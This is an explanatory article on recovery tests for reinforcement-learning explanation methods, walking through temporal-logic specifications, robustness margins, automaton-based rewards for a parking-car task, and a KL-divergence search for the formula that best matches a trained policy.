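# Testing explanation methods for reinforcement-learning agents by recovering a known formal specification

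## What a recovery test is, and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and people cannot read its aims from its weights. Explanation methods try to express those aims in a form people can understand. A recovery test is one way to check such a method. The experimenter writes a goal as a logical formula, trains an agent on it, hides the formula from the method, and checks whether the method returns the same formula.

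A parking task makes a good small case. Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2024), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a simulated car to satisfy

F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∧ ¬wall)

The formula requires the car to reach its parking spot at some time and to keep clear of the other car and the walls at all times. A search program then tried to recover the formula from the trained car. The program could query the car's controller and use the simulator, but it had no access to the formula. It chose from 96 formulas of the same general shape and found the right one in some runs but not others.

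### Why explanations are hard to check

An explanation of a trained agent can't be checked against known answers the way an image classifier can be checked against labelled pictures. The designers know which reward they used in training, but they don't know what the network learned from it, which is what the explanation is supposed to capture.

Without an answer key, people tend to judge an explanation by whether it sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to humans. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's real reasoning, and an explanation can easily have one without the other.

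The Atari game Breakout is a well-documented example. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall (a "tunnel") lets the ball reach the top layers. Researchers often explain game-playing agents with saliency maps, which are heat maps that mark the parts of the screen with the most influence on the network's output. For one Breakout agent, the map lit up over the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) moved the tunnel by reflecting the brick pattern, and the bright patch did not follow it. They also collected 46 claims about agent behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

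Checking explanation methods is also difficult. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reported that some popular saliency methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on the data it learned from. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of those conclusions may be artefacts of the tasks used in the tests, and attributed the difficulty of evaluating these methods to the lack of ground truth about what a correct map would look like. The problem extends beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several families of methods that return plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, where there is nothing to explain. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures of faithfulness, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied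 Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that the results of these measures can vary with the task and the model.

A recovery test provides a known answer to check explanations against, because the experimenter chooses the specification the agent is trained to follow. However, what the agent learned may differ from that specification.

### States, actions and policies

The state describes the situation at one moment. In the parking task it is a list of 19 numbers. The action is what the agent does next, here a pair of numbers. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the set of states, the set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state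 depends only on the present state and action.

A policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Here the policy is usually a neural network. The goal of training is a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. An episode is one run from start to finish. A parking episode ends when the car reaches its spot or hits a wall or the other car.

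The target policy is the trained policy that the method has to explain. It contains more information than a recording of its episodes. A recording of the car turning left shows one action, but the policy also gives the probability of going straight on, as well as probabilities for states the car never visited. Yuasa and colleagues use this extra information in their search by comparing the target's action probabilities with those of policies trained on other formulas.

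### Reading a formula

A specification is a precise statement of what an agent must achieve and avoid. In the parking task, it is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. Software engineers have long used LTL to specify how programs should behave, and roboticists have since adopted it, as described in the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026).

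The smallest piece of a formula is a predicate, a yes-or-no condition on a single state. Every predicate in the parking task has the form f(s) < c, where f(s) is a quantity computed from the state and c is a threshold. "Goal" is true when the car is less than 1 unit from its spot, "other car" when it is less than 3 units from the other car, and "wall" when it is less than 4 units from a wall. These short names can be slightly misleading. For example, ¬wall means that the car is at least 4 units from any wall, though Yuasa and colleagues paraphrase it as not hitting the wall.

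Formulas combine predicates using three connectives: ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), and ∨ ("or", which is true when at least one side is true). Two temporal operators turn a condition on single states into a condition on a whole episode. F(φ), "eventually φ", is true if φ holds in at least one state of the episode. G(φ), "always" or "globally φ", is true if φ holds in every state. LTL also has the operators "next" and "until", but the search omits them and covers only formulas of the form F(…) ∧ G(…). The F part is the task clause and the G part is the constraint clause.

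Here is an invented parking episode with five states, numbered 0 to 4.

| Step | Distance to goal | Distance to other car | Distance to wall | goal? | other car? | wall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | no | no | no |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | no | no | no |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 | no | no | no |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.0 | yes | no | no |

The formula F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∧ ¬wall) is evaluated from the inside out. "Goal" is true at step 4, and F requires it to be true in only one state, so the task clause holds. "Other car" and "wall" are false at every step, so ¬other car ∧ ¬wall is always true and the constraint clause holds. Because both clauses hold, the episode satisfies the formula.

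If the other car had come within 2.8 units at step 2, ¬other car would be false at that step. G requires its condition to hold at every step, so the episode would violate the formula even though the car still parks. Replacing the inner ∧ with ∨ changes the constraint clause to G(¬other car ∨ ¬wall), which forbids only being close to the other car and the wall at the same time. Both versions of the episode satisfy that weaker formula.

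### Robustness

True and false are coarse. They give the same verdict on a car that clears the wall by a hair and on one that clears it by ten units. Robustness is the signed margin by which a formula holds: positive when there is room to spare, negative when the formula fails. The idea comes from signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued quantities, and Yuasa and colleagues use these rules:

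- for a predicate f(s) < c, the robustness is c − f(s);
- for "not φ", flip the sign of φ's robustness;
- for "φ and φ′", take the smaller of the two values (min);
- for "φ or φ′", take the larger (max);
- for G(φ), take the smallest value of φ over all steps;
- for F(φ), take the largest value of φ over all steps.

The last two rules follow from the middle ones. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats temporal operators as "and" and "or" along the time axis. G(φ) means "φ at step 0 and φ at step 1 and …", so its value is the minimum over the steps. F(φ) joins the same terms with "or", so its value is the maximum.

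On the original five-step episode the margins come out as follows.

| Step | goal (1 − distance) | ¬other car (distance − 3) | ¬wall (distance − 4) | ¬other car ∧ ¬wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −6.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The largest number in the goal column is 0.4, so F(goal) has robustness 0.4. The smallest number in the last column is 0.5, so the constraint clause has robustness 0.5. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of these, 0.4. In the version where the other car comes within 2.8 units at step 2, ¬other car falls to −0.2 at that step, so the constraint clause and the whole formula also have robustness −0.2. If the constraint clause used ∨ instead of ∧, its robustness would still be 1.0 in this version, and that of the whole formula would be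 0.4.

*Logical Signal Processing* (2020) restates a theorem that a positive margin means the episode satisfies the formula, a negative margin means it violates the formula, and changes smaller than a positive margin cannot turn satisfaction into violation. In the example, the episode would still satisfy the formula if every distance shifted by less than 0.4. A margin of exactly zero does not show whether the formula is satisfied or violated. For example, a car exactly 4 units from the wall satisfies ¬wall with a margin of 0.

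Robustness also discards much of the information about an episode. The 0.4 comes from one predicate at one step, and the car could have stayed much farther from the walls without changing it. No parking episode can score above 1 on this formula, because a distance cannot fall below zero and F(goal) therefore cannot exceed 1. This matters because Yuasa and colleagues build their training rewards from the same margins.

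### The four steps of the test

1. Write the formula. The experimenter chooses predicates and combines them into a ground-truth formula, the one on which the agent will train. It should be a formula that the explanation method is able to express, since otherwise the method has no chance of returning it.
2. Train the target. The experimenter turns the formula into a reward, with the help of a small state machine (an automaton) that tracks progress through the formula, and trains a policy on that reward.
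3. Run the method blind. The method receives the target policy but not the ground-truth formula, and returns a formula of its own.
4. Compare the returned formula with the ground-truth formula.

The search by Yuasa and colleagues is only partly "blind", because it receives the target policy, the MDP and the set of predicates. (An MDP formally includes a reward, but the search replaces it with its own reward for each candidate formula.) In the parking task, the experimenters have therefore already decided that three distances matter and that the thresholds are 1, 3 and 4. The search has to find which predicates belong in the task clause and which in the constraint clause, which are negated, and how they are connected. This is still a nontrivial problem, but it has only 96 possible answers. The capture-the-flag game in the same paper has four predicates and 640 possible answers.

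The comparison in step 4 takes more than matching the text, because two formulas can be written differently and still express the same requirement. Yuasa and colleagues' poster for the paper calls a match "Ground-Truth Recovery".

### Three separate questions

Whether an explanation is good involves three separate questions that need different kinds of evidence, so a match alone does not prove that it is good.

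A recovery test directly shows only whether the explanation method found the training formula. The experimenter compares the recovered formula with the training formula, without needing to look at the agent again.

Whether a formula describes the agent's behaviour is a separate question from whether it matches the training formula, and answering it requires observing the agent. Training is imperfect, so a car trained on the parking formula might still hit the other car in one episode out of ten. A method that returned the training formula would then have recovered the intended behaviour but missed the fault. A worse possibility is goal misgeneralisation. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an agent staying capable in unfamiliar conditions but pursuing an unintended proxy. A formula can also be true of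 every episode without being the training formula. For example, the version with G(¬other car ∨ ¬wall) is true whenever the ground-truth formula is. A catch-all formula, one weakened so far that almost any behaviour satisfies it, describes the agent correctly but is nearly useless as an explanation.

Showing that the formula helps a person requires evidence from people using it. Rachum and colleagues observe that each way of evaluating explanations relies on a different definition of understanding. Satisfaction ratings treat it as feeling that one understands, fidelity measures treat it as having a simpler model that gives similar results, and prediction tests treat it as being able to predict the outputs. They propose measuring whether an explanation helps someone repair a broken agent. A recovery test does not measure understanding in any of these ways.

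People's feeling that they understand an explanation seems to be a particularly poor guide to whether they do. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents on four known goals and asked 100 people to pick the right goal from an explanation. People were right 53.0% of the time with the best of four explanation methods and 22.5% with the worst, while guessing would have given 25%. How well people said they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right.

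Those explanations were videos, heat maps and short descriptions. People also misjudge formulas, even though a formula has an exact meaning. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, read temporal-logic specifications for an agent in a capture-the-flag game. They judged whether each specification would keep the agent out of harm and let it finish its task. Their accuracy averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They tended to approve specifications, which raised their scores on valid ones and lowered them on invalid ones.

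## Training a policy on a known formula

Before the search can start, the experimenter needs a target policy trained on the ground-truth formula. Training algorithms maximise numerical rewards, so the formula has to be converted into a reward. Yuasa and colleagues do this with a method that Li, Serlin and colleagues introduced in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (2019). That paper used the method to teach two robot arms to cook and serve a hot dog, with all the training in simulation.

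A simpler way is to use each episode's robustness score as the reward. Li, Ma and Belta (2017) did this in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, where the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected robustness. The drawback is that the agent gets only one number per episode. In the five-step parking episode above, the score of 0.4 doesn't show which earlier actions helped. The 2019 method instead gives rewards step by step, which requires a running record of how much of the formula the agent has satisfied so far.

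### From formula to automaton

The experimenter starts by choosing predicates and thresholds and writing the formula. A useful check at this stage is whether the environment allows the formula to be true. For example, if the parking spot were 2 units from a wall, a car could not be in the spot and stay at least 4 units from the wall. F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∧ ¬wall) would then be impossible to satisfy, although this would not be clear from the formula alone. Li and colleagues add general facts to the formula, such as "the gripper cannot be both open and closed", which can expose some impossible tasks before training.

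The next step is to convert the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that is in one of a few states at any time and moves between them according to which predicates are true. The parking automaton has three states. It starts in "driving". "Parked" is the accepting state, meaning the task is done, and "violated" is a trap state, which the automaton can never leave.

| From | To | Condition |
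|---|---|---|
| driving | driving | ¬goal ∧ ¬other car ∧ ¬wall |
| driving | parked | goal ∧ ¬other car ∧ ¬wall |
| driving | violated | other car ∨ wall |
| parked | parked | ¬other car ∧ ¬wall |
| parked | violated | other car ∨ wall |
| violated | violated | always |

At every step, exactly one condition for leaving or staying in the current state is true, so that condition determines the automaton's next state. The two "parked" rows are included because G covers the whole episode, including any time after arrival. They are never used in the parking task because the episode ends when the car arrives.

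Every formula of the form F(…) ∧ G(…) gives an automaton with the same three states, and only the conditions differ. The cooking automaton in the hot-dog task was much larger, with 22 states and 43 transitions. Li and colleagues warn that automata can grow quickly with the formula. They also warn that their reward may work less well when the automaton can loop back to an earlier state, which the three-state automaton cannot do.

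The experimenter then adds the automaton's state to the environment's state and trains the policy on pairs (s, q), where s describes the car and its surroundings and q is "driving", "parked" or "violated". This is necessary because the right action can depend on what has already happened. For example, a robot arm next to a grill should act differently before and after it has put the sausage on, but its position may not show which stage it has reached. The automaton's state records the stage, so the next state and the reward again depend only on the current state and action, as an MDP requires.

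### Sparse and dense rewards

Yuasa and colleagues use two rewards. Write q for the automaton's state before a step, q′ for its state afterwards, and ρ for the robustness, at the current environment state, of the condition on a transition. The sparse reward is

- 0 if the automaton stays where it is (q′ = q);
- −ρ of the transition from q to q′ if q′ is a trap;
- ρ of the transition from q to q′ otherwise.

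When the car enters the trap, the condition for entering it is true and so has positive robustness, which the minus sign turns into a penalty.

The dense reward changes only the first case. While the automaton stays in the same state, the agent receives β times the robustness of the best available transition to a different, non-trap state. The scaling factor β is at least 0 and less than 1. From "driving", the only such transition leads to "parked". Here are both rewards for the original five-step episode, using an invented value of β = 0.1.

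| Step | Robustness of driving → parked | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | −6.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The dense reward rises as the car gets closer, so the agent can learn from an episode in which it never parks. With the sparse reward, an untrained car that wanders without hitting anything receives zero at every step and has nothing to learn from. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) describes the same difficulty, where the agent gets feedback only after substantial progress on the task. Yuasa and colleagues used the sparse reward for capture-the-flag, which is played on a small grid, and the dense one for parking and robot navigation, where states and actions are continuous.

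The sparse reward has the advantage of staying closer to the formula. The dense reward can rank episodes in the wrong order. In the version of the episode where the other car comes within 2.8 units at step 2, the automaton enters the trap with a penalty of 0.2. If the agent receives nothing after that and there is no discounting, then with β = 0.1 the successful episode totals −1.4 and the violating one −1.6, which is the right order. With β = 0.2 the totals are −3.2 and −3.0, and the violating episode scores higher because the agent avoids two more steps of negative reward. The sparse totals are 0.4 and −0.2 for any value of β.

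Potential-based shaping is a known way to add guidance without this side effect. It assigns a value Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. These additions largely cancel over an episode, so the agent gains nothing from them by taking a shortcut into the trap. Bagatella and colleagues prove, under a condition on the discounting, that a policy that is optimal with their shaped reward is also optimal without the shaping. But their Φ depends only on the automaton's state, which stays at "driving" until the car arrives or breaks a constraint. For the parking task, Φ would have to depend on distance to the goal.

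Two details of the dense reward are also easy to get wrong in code. First, the "best available transition" must exclude staying in the current state. At step 0, the condition for staying in "driving" has robustness 2.0 and the condition for parking has −8.0, so a program that included staying would reward the car for keeping away from its spot. Second, a trap has no exits, so the rule gives no value for a car already in one. The program has to end the episode there or set a value by hand.

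### Why the trained policy can still break its formula

Once the reward is defined, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. Yuasa and colleagues used standard algorithms with default or published settings. Nothing in this pipeline guarantees that the trained network satisfies the formula, although Manganaris and colleagues note that formal methods can give guarantees for controllers built with traditional planning algorithms.

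One reason is that even the sparse reward doesn't measure the chance of satisfying the formula. Suppose a cautious policy parks in 90% of episodes with a margin of 0.2, and a fast one parks in 50% with a margin of 0.9, because it is deeper inside the spot when the arrival registers. In their remaining episodes, both enter the trap and receive a penalty of 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the cautious policy averages 0.17 and the fast one 0.40. A perfect optimiser would therefore choose the fast policy, even though it violates the formula in half its episodes. These numbers are invented, but the reward allows such a case.

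The thresholds also affect the balance. In the robot-navigation task, "goal" means within 0.3 units of the goal and "vase" means within 0.1 units of a vase. Distances cannot be negative, so the reward on reaching the goal is at most 0.3. The penalty for entering the trap by touching a vase is at most 0.1, but the robot also loses any reward it could still have earned. Changing the units or threshold of one predicate changes how much reward the agent can lose by ignoring it.

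Training may also stop too early or get stuck. Li and colleagues tested their hot-dog policy separately at each stage of the automaton. The policy was slow to learn to flip the grill switch because the reward came only when the switch flipped. Its final success rate was lower for applying ketchup than for the other stages.

They also tested how well a penalty enforces constraints. Their full method uses control barrier functions, a safety filter that adjusts the agent's actions as little as possible to keep the system safe. The arms stayed safe throughout training with the filter. When a penalty was used instead, the arms became safer over time but still broke the constraints during training, and the final policies were noticeably less successful. Yuasa and colleagues rely on a penalty in their rewards, which is probably still the better choice for a recovery test. A filter could keep the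 car off the walls even if the network had never learned to avoid them, and the network's action probabilities might then contain no trace of the constraint that the search is supposed to find.

Chance also affects outcomes. In capture-the-flag, a blue agent caught next to the red agent in red territory dies with probability 75%. In the parking task, the other car moves left or right depending on a random starting position, and the trained car sometimes hits it. Yuasa and colleagues attribute these crashes to randomness in the environment. They may be right, but an undertrained policy would also crash sometimes. Training for longer, or from other random seeds, would help distinguish the two explanations, because a policy that avoided the crashes would show that they were not inevitable.

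### What theory says about learning temporal-logic goals

Better algorithms and more training would help with some of this, but there is also a theoretical limit. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which LTL formulas an agent can learn with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It must do this in every environment, using a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

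Their Theorem 1 states that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps H. "The light is on for the first two steps" is finitary. F(goal) is not, because a car that has not arrived may still arrive, and G(¬wall) is not, because a car that has kept clear so far may still get too close. The parking formula combines these two and isn't finitary either.

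The proof rests on a pair of environments that look the same until something rare happens. The agent has two actions. One can lead to a good state and the other to a bad state, each with probability p per attempt, and otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ only in which action is the good one. After N attempts, the probability that the agent has seen nothing informative is at least (1 − p)^N. In that case it can only guess, and in at least one of the two environments it guesses wrong at least half the time. To keep the failure probability below δ it therefore needs

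N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, that is 16 attempts if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because p is unknown to the agent, no number of attempts fixed in advance is guaranteed to be enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on an environment of this kind, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

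The theorem concerns runs that never end and guarantees that hold in every possible environment, so it doesn't predict that the parking car will fail. If a time limit caps each episode, the capped formula is finitary and such guarantees become possible, at least for environments with finitely many states. Yang and colleagues also note that guarantees are possible when the smallest transition probability is known, and someone who runs a simulator may well know it. They leave open whether agents can learn LTL-like goals with altered meanings, including versions for finite episodes, with similar guarantees.

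If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 episodes, training may never teach the car to handle it, and a normal evaluation will probably miss it too. In a recovery test, the experimenter has to measure how well the target follows its formula, but the measurement covers only the situations that came up.

### What to report about the target

The most useful number is the satisfaction rate, the share of fresh episodes in which the formula holds. The experimenter should report it for each clause, and for each predicate within the constraint clause, using the same thresholds as the formula. Counting crashes isn't enough, since a car that passes 3.5 units from a wall breaks the constraint without crashing. Here is an invented report on 200 parking episodes.

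| Requirement | Episodes that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| F(goal) | 180 (90%) |
| G(¬other car) | 170 (85%) |
| G(¬wall) | 200 (100%) |
| whole formula | 166 (83%) |

Under this target, the car parks 90% of the time, but that figure includes 14 of the 34 failures, in which the car parked after passing too close to the other car. In another 16, it broke both clauses, for example by crashing before arrival. In the remaining 4, it kept clear of everything but never arrived.

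The target policy may have scored 100% on avoiding walls only because the car rarely goes near one. Training another policy on F(goal) alone gives a baseline. If that policy avoids walls just as reliably, the score is not evidence that the target policy learned the wall constraint.

Testing a policy on more episodes gives a more precise estimate of its success rate. Li and colleagues tested each final policy on 30 trials and counted those with robustness above zero as successes. With 27 successes out of 30, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 74% to 97%. With 180 out of 200, it narrows to about 85% to 93%. Even 200 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%. Researchers should also state whether the policy sampled its actions or always took the most probable one, since this can change the success rate. Sampling is the natural choice here because the search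 compares action probabilities.

Training is random, so a single target policy may be unusually good or bad. The experimenter should train several from different seeds, report the rates for all of them, and say how they chose the one to be explained. Repeating the search does not replace this step, because the trained policy stays the same. Yuasa and colleagues, for example, start their searches from different formulas but try to explain the same policy each time.

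Finally, when the target fails, the experimenter should record which predicate it violates first, at what step, and from what starting position. These records help in interpreting the search results. In the parking task, the runner-up formula described a car that eventually encounters the other car, and Yuasa and colleagues interpreted it as capturing the target's occasional collisions. That interpretation is much more convincing if the car collides in one episode in five than in one in a thousand.

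## Searching for the formula that best matches a policy

After training the target policy and recording its failures, the experimenter hides the formula and runs the explanation method. Yuasa and colleagues' method assumes that if a car learned to park while avoiding walls, a second car trained on "park while avoiding walls" should act much like it, and a car trained on something else should not. Their program picks a candidate formula, trains a new policy on it with the rewards described above, and compares this policy's action probabilities with the target's. It then tries similar formulas and keeps whichever gives the closest match.

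### The candidate formulas

Every candidate has the form F(φF) ∧ G(φG). The user supplies a list of predicates, and each appears exactly once, possibly negated, in either the task clause or the constraint clause. Neither clause may be empty.

Within a clause, the predicates fall into one or two groups. In conjunctive normal form (CNF), "or" joins the predicates inside a group and "and" joins the groups, as in a ∧ (b ∨ c). Disjunctive normal form (DNF) swaps the connectives, as in a ∨ (b ∧ c).

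This template can't express a requirement to reach two goals at different times or in a set order, because F(a ∧ b) means that a and b hold at the same step. Every candidate must also include every predicate the user lists. If an agent trains on F(goal) ∧ G(¬wall) and the user also lists "other car", none of the candidates is the training formula, so the search can't recover it.

The program stores a candidate formula as a row of 3N + 2 bits, with three bits describing each of the N predicates. Here is one way to write the parking formula, F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∧ ¬wall).

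| Bit | goal | other car | wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain (0) or negated (1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| in F (0) or in G (1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| first group (0) or second group (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two bits give the normal form of each clause, 0 for CNF and 1 for DNF, and here both are 0. Other rows produce the same formula. For example, the two constraint predicates could share a group, with the constraint clause in DNF. A reimplementation of the encoding is worth testing on a few formulas first, because in an example table in an earlier version of the paper, the bits listed for F(ψ1 ∨ ψ2) seem to decode to F(ψ1 ∧ ψ2).

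Three predicates can be divided between the two clauses in 2³ − 2 = 6 ways, because neither clause can be empty. One clause holds a single predicate and the other holds two, joined by either ∧ or ∨, which gives 2 choices. Each predicate can be plain or negated, which gives 2³ = 8 sign patterns. The total is 6 × 2 × 8 = 96, the number Yuasa and colleagues report for parking.

A direct count gives 1,408 formulas for four predicates, whereas Yuasa and colleagues report 640 for capture-the-flag. There are 2⁴ − 2 = 14 ways to divide the predicates between two clauses. In 6 of these, each clause holds two predicates, with 2 × 2 = 4 choices of connectives. In the other 8, one clause holds three predicates, which can combine in 8 ways: all with ∧, all with ∨, three versions of a ∧ (b ∨ c), and three of a ∨ (b ∧ c). With 16 sign patterns, the total is 16 × (6 × 4 + 8 × 8) = 1,408.

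The paper's figure matches the count without mixed forms, 16 × (6 × 4 + 8 × 2) = 640, but the search did consider mixed forms. The runner-up in capture-the-flag has a constraint clause of the type (a ∧ b) ∨ c, which requires either that the blue agent is outside its own territory and the red agent is not at the blue flag, or that the blue agent is not next to the red agent. The published description doesn't resolve the discrepancy, though 640 looks like an undercount. If so, the paper's percentages are too high, because they use 640 as the total. For example, a search reported as covering "8.13%" of the space examined 52 formulas, which is 3.7% of 1,408.

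### Why counting satisfied episodes is not enough

A method that skipped the extra training would need less computation. It would record the target's episodes, check each candidate formula against them, and return the one that holds most often. But this would favor weak formulas, because they hold more often than strong ones.

The candidate F(¬goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∨ ¬wall) requires the car to be outside its parking spot at some time and never to be close to the other car and a wall at once. A car that never moved could satisfy this formula. In the invented report on 200 episodes above, the car never came too close to a wall, so the constraint clause holds in every episode. If the car also always starts outside its spot, the task clause always holds and the formula scores 200 out of 200, compared with 166 for the ground-truth formula.

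A better target does not solve this catch-all problem. Even if the car satisfied its training formula in all 200 episodes, the two formulas would only tie, because whenever one formula implies another, the weaker one holds at least as often, whatever the data. Comparing robustness doesn't help either, because on the original five-step episode the catch-all formula has a robustness of 1.0 and the ground-truth formula has 0.4.

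Catch-alls are also common in the search space. Suppose the car starts far from its spot, the other car and the walls, so that all three predicates are false at step 0. Reversing every sign in a clause and swapping ∧ with ∨ turns a true clause into a false one, so each clause is true at the start in half of the candidates. In 48 of the 96 candidates, the constraint clause is already broken at step 0. In another 24, the task is complete before the car moves, so the car only has to keep the constraint. In the remaining 24, which include the ground-truth formula, the car still has to complete the task.

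Many other methods also take "negative" episodes from another policy and look for the formula that best separates the two sets. A catch-all formula does badly here because it accepts the negatives too. Others use only the target's episodes and measure tightness, which favours formulas that the data only just satisfy. Yuasa and colleagues object that the resulting formula then depends on how the data were generated. *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026) still criticises existing methods for explanations too loose to give much insight.

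Training a policy on each candidate formula addresses the problem more directly. A car trained on F(¬goal) completes its task at the first step, and the formula gives it no incentive to approach the parking spot. The target policy steers firmly near the spot, so the two cars should behave differently there, even though the target policy's episodes satisfy both formulas.

### Scoring a candidate

The score compares the two policies state by state. For a state s, the program takes the candidate policy's action probabilities, πφ(a|s), and the target's, πtar(a|s), and computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

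D_KL(πφ‖πtar) = Σ πφ(a|s) log [πφ(a|s) / πtar(a|s)]

The sum runs over the actions. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. In the parking task, the policy outputs two continuous actions, steering and acceleration, and the program averages their divergences.

The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Suppose the target goes left or right equally often to get around an obstacle and drives straight at it with probability 0.001. A candidate that always goes left has a divergence of about 0.69, while one that always drives straight has a divergence of about 6.9. So the divergence is modest when a candidate is narrower than the target, but large when it does what the target avoids. If the order were reversed, the always-left candidate would also have a large divergence, because the target often goes right and this candidate never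 does.

Next, the program gives each state the weight 1 − H/H_max, where H = −Σ πtar(a|s) log πtar(a|s) is the entropy of the target's action probabilities in that state. Entropy is zero when the target always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, H_max, when all actions are equally likely. The program then divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. The weighted KL divergence is the average of the states' divergences using these weights. The paper's "utility" is the negative of this number, so the highest utility means the closest match.

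This invented example has two states and three actions (left, straight, right), and uses natural logarithms. The target assigns most of its probability to left when near a wall and equal probability to all three actions in open space.

| | Near a wall | In open space |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Candidate A | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Candidate B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
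| Divergence of A | 0.044 | 0.987 |
| Divergence of B | 0.934 | 0 |
| Target's H/H_max | 0.359 | 1 |
| Weight before scaling | 0.641 | 0 |
| Weight after scaling | 1 | 0 |

A plain average gives 0.52 for A and 0.47 for B, so B would be chosen even though it ignores the wall. The weighted average gives 0.044 for A and 0.934 for B. Open space does not affect the weighted average, because the target favors no action there.

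This weighting helps against catch-alls if, as seems likely, they tend to produce undecided policies like B. Yuasa and colleagues' poster lists this as the measure's benefit, with "eventually do anything" as the example of a catch-all. However, the weighting can also hide real differences. Candidate A almost always turns left in open space, perhaps because its formula includes a goal on the left that is irrelevant to the target. That would be good evidence against A's formula, but the weights discard it. The paper's introduction suggests that a target's lack of preference could help to tell explanations apart, but the score gives the least weight to states where the target has no preference.

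A state can also get a high weight without being relevant, because a neural network can choose an action with high certainty in a state that never appeared in its training. The program samples states at random (5,000 in an earlier version of the paper) rather than from the target's episodes, so the sample may include such states.

The program samples only non-trap states, those that don't send the automaton into its trap. Each candidate has its own automaton, and the search can't use the ground-truth one, so it presumably uses the candidate's. If so, it may compare two candidates with the target on different sets of states. If a candidate has a constraint such as G(wall), which requires the car to stay within 4 units of a wall, the search would compare it with the target only near walls. Part of the difference between two scores could then come from the states alone. A reimplementation could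 avoid this by using the same set of states for all candidates.

For continuous actions, entropy can be negative and depends on the units, so measuring steering in degrees rather than radians can change the weights. The experimenter should fix the units and H_max before the search and report both.

### Choosing among replicate policies

Two training runs on the same formula can produce different policies that are both good. For example, one policy may steer a car to the left of an obstacle and the other to the right. Yuasa and colleagues therefore train one or three policies, called replicates, for each formula and use one to represent that formula.

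The paper gives two rules for choosing a replicate. In the text, the rule is to take the one with the highest entropy. This makes sense because the formula doesn't determine the choice between left and right, and a policy that still takes both adds the least preference beyond what the formula specifies. However, a half-trained policy also has high entropy, so the rule could favour a bad one. In Algorithm 2, the pseudocode for evaluating formulas, the rule is instead to take the replicate with the highest utility, which is the one closest to the target.

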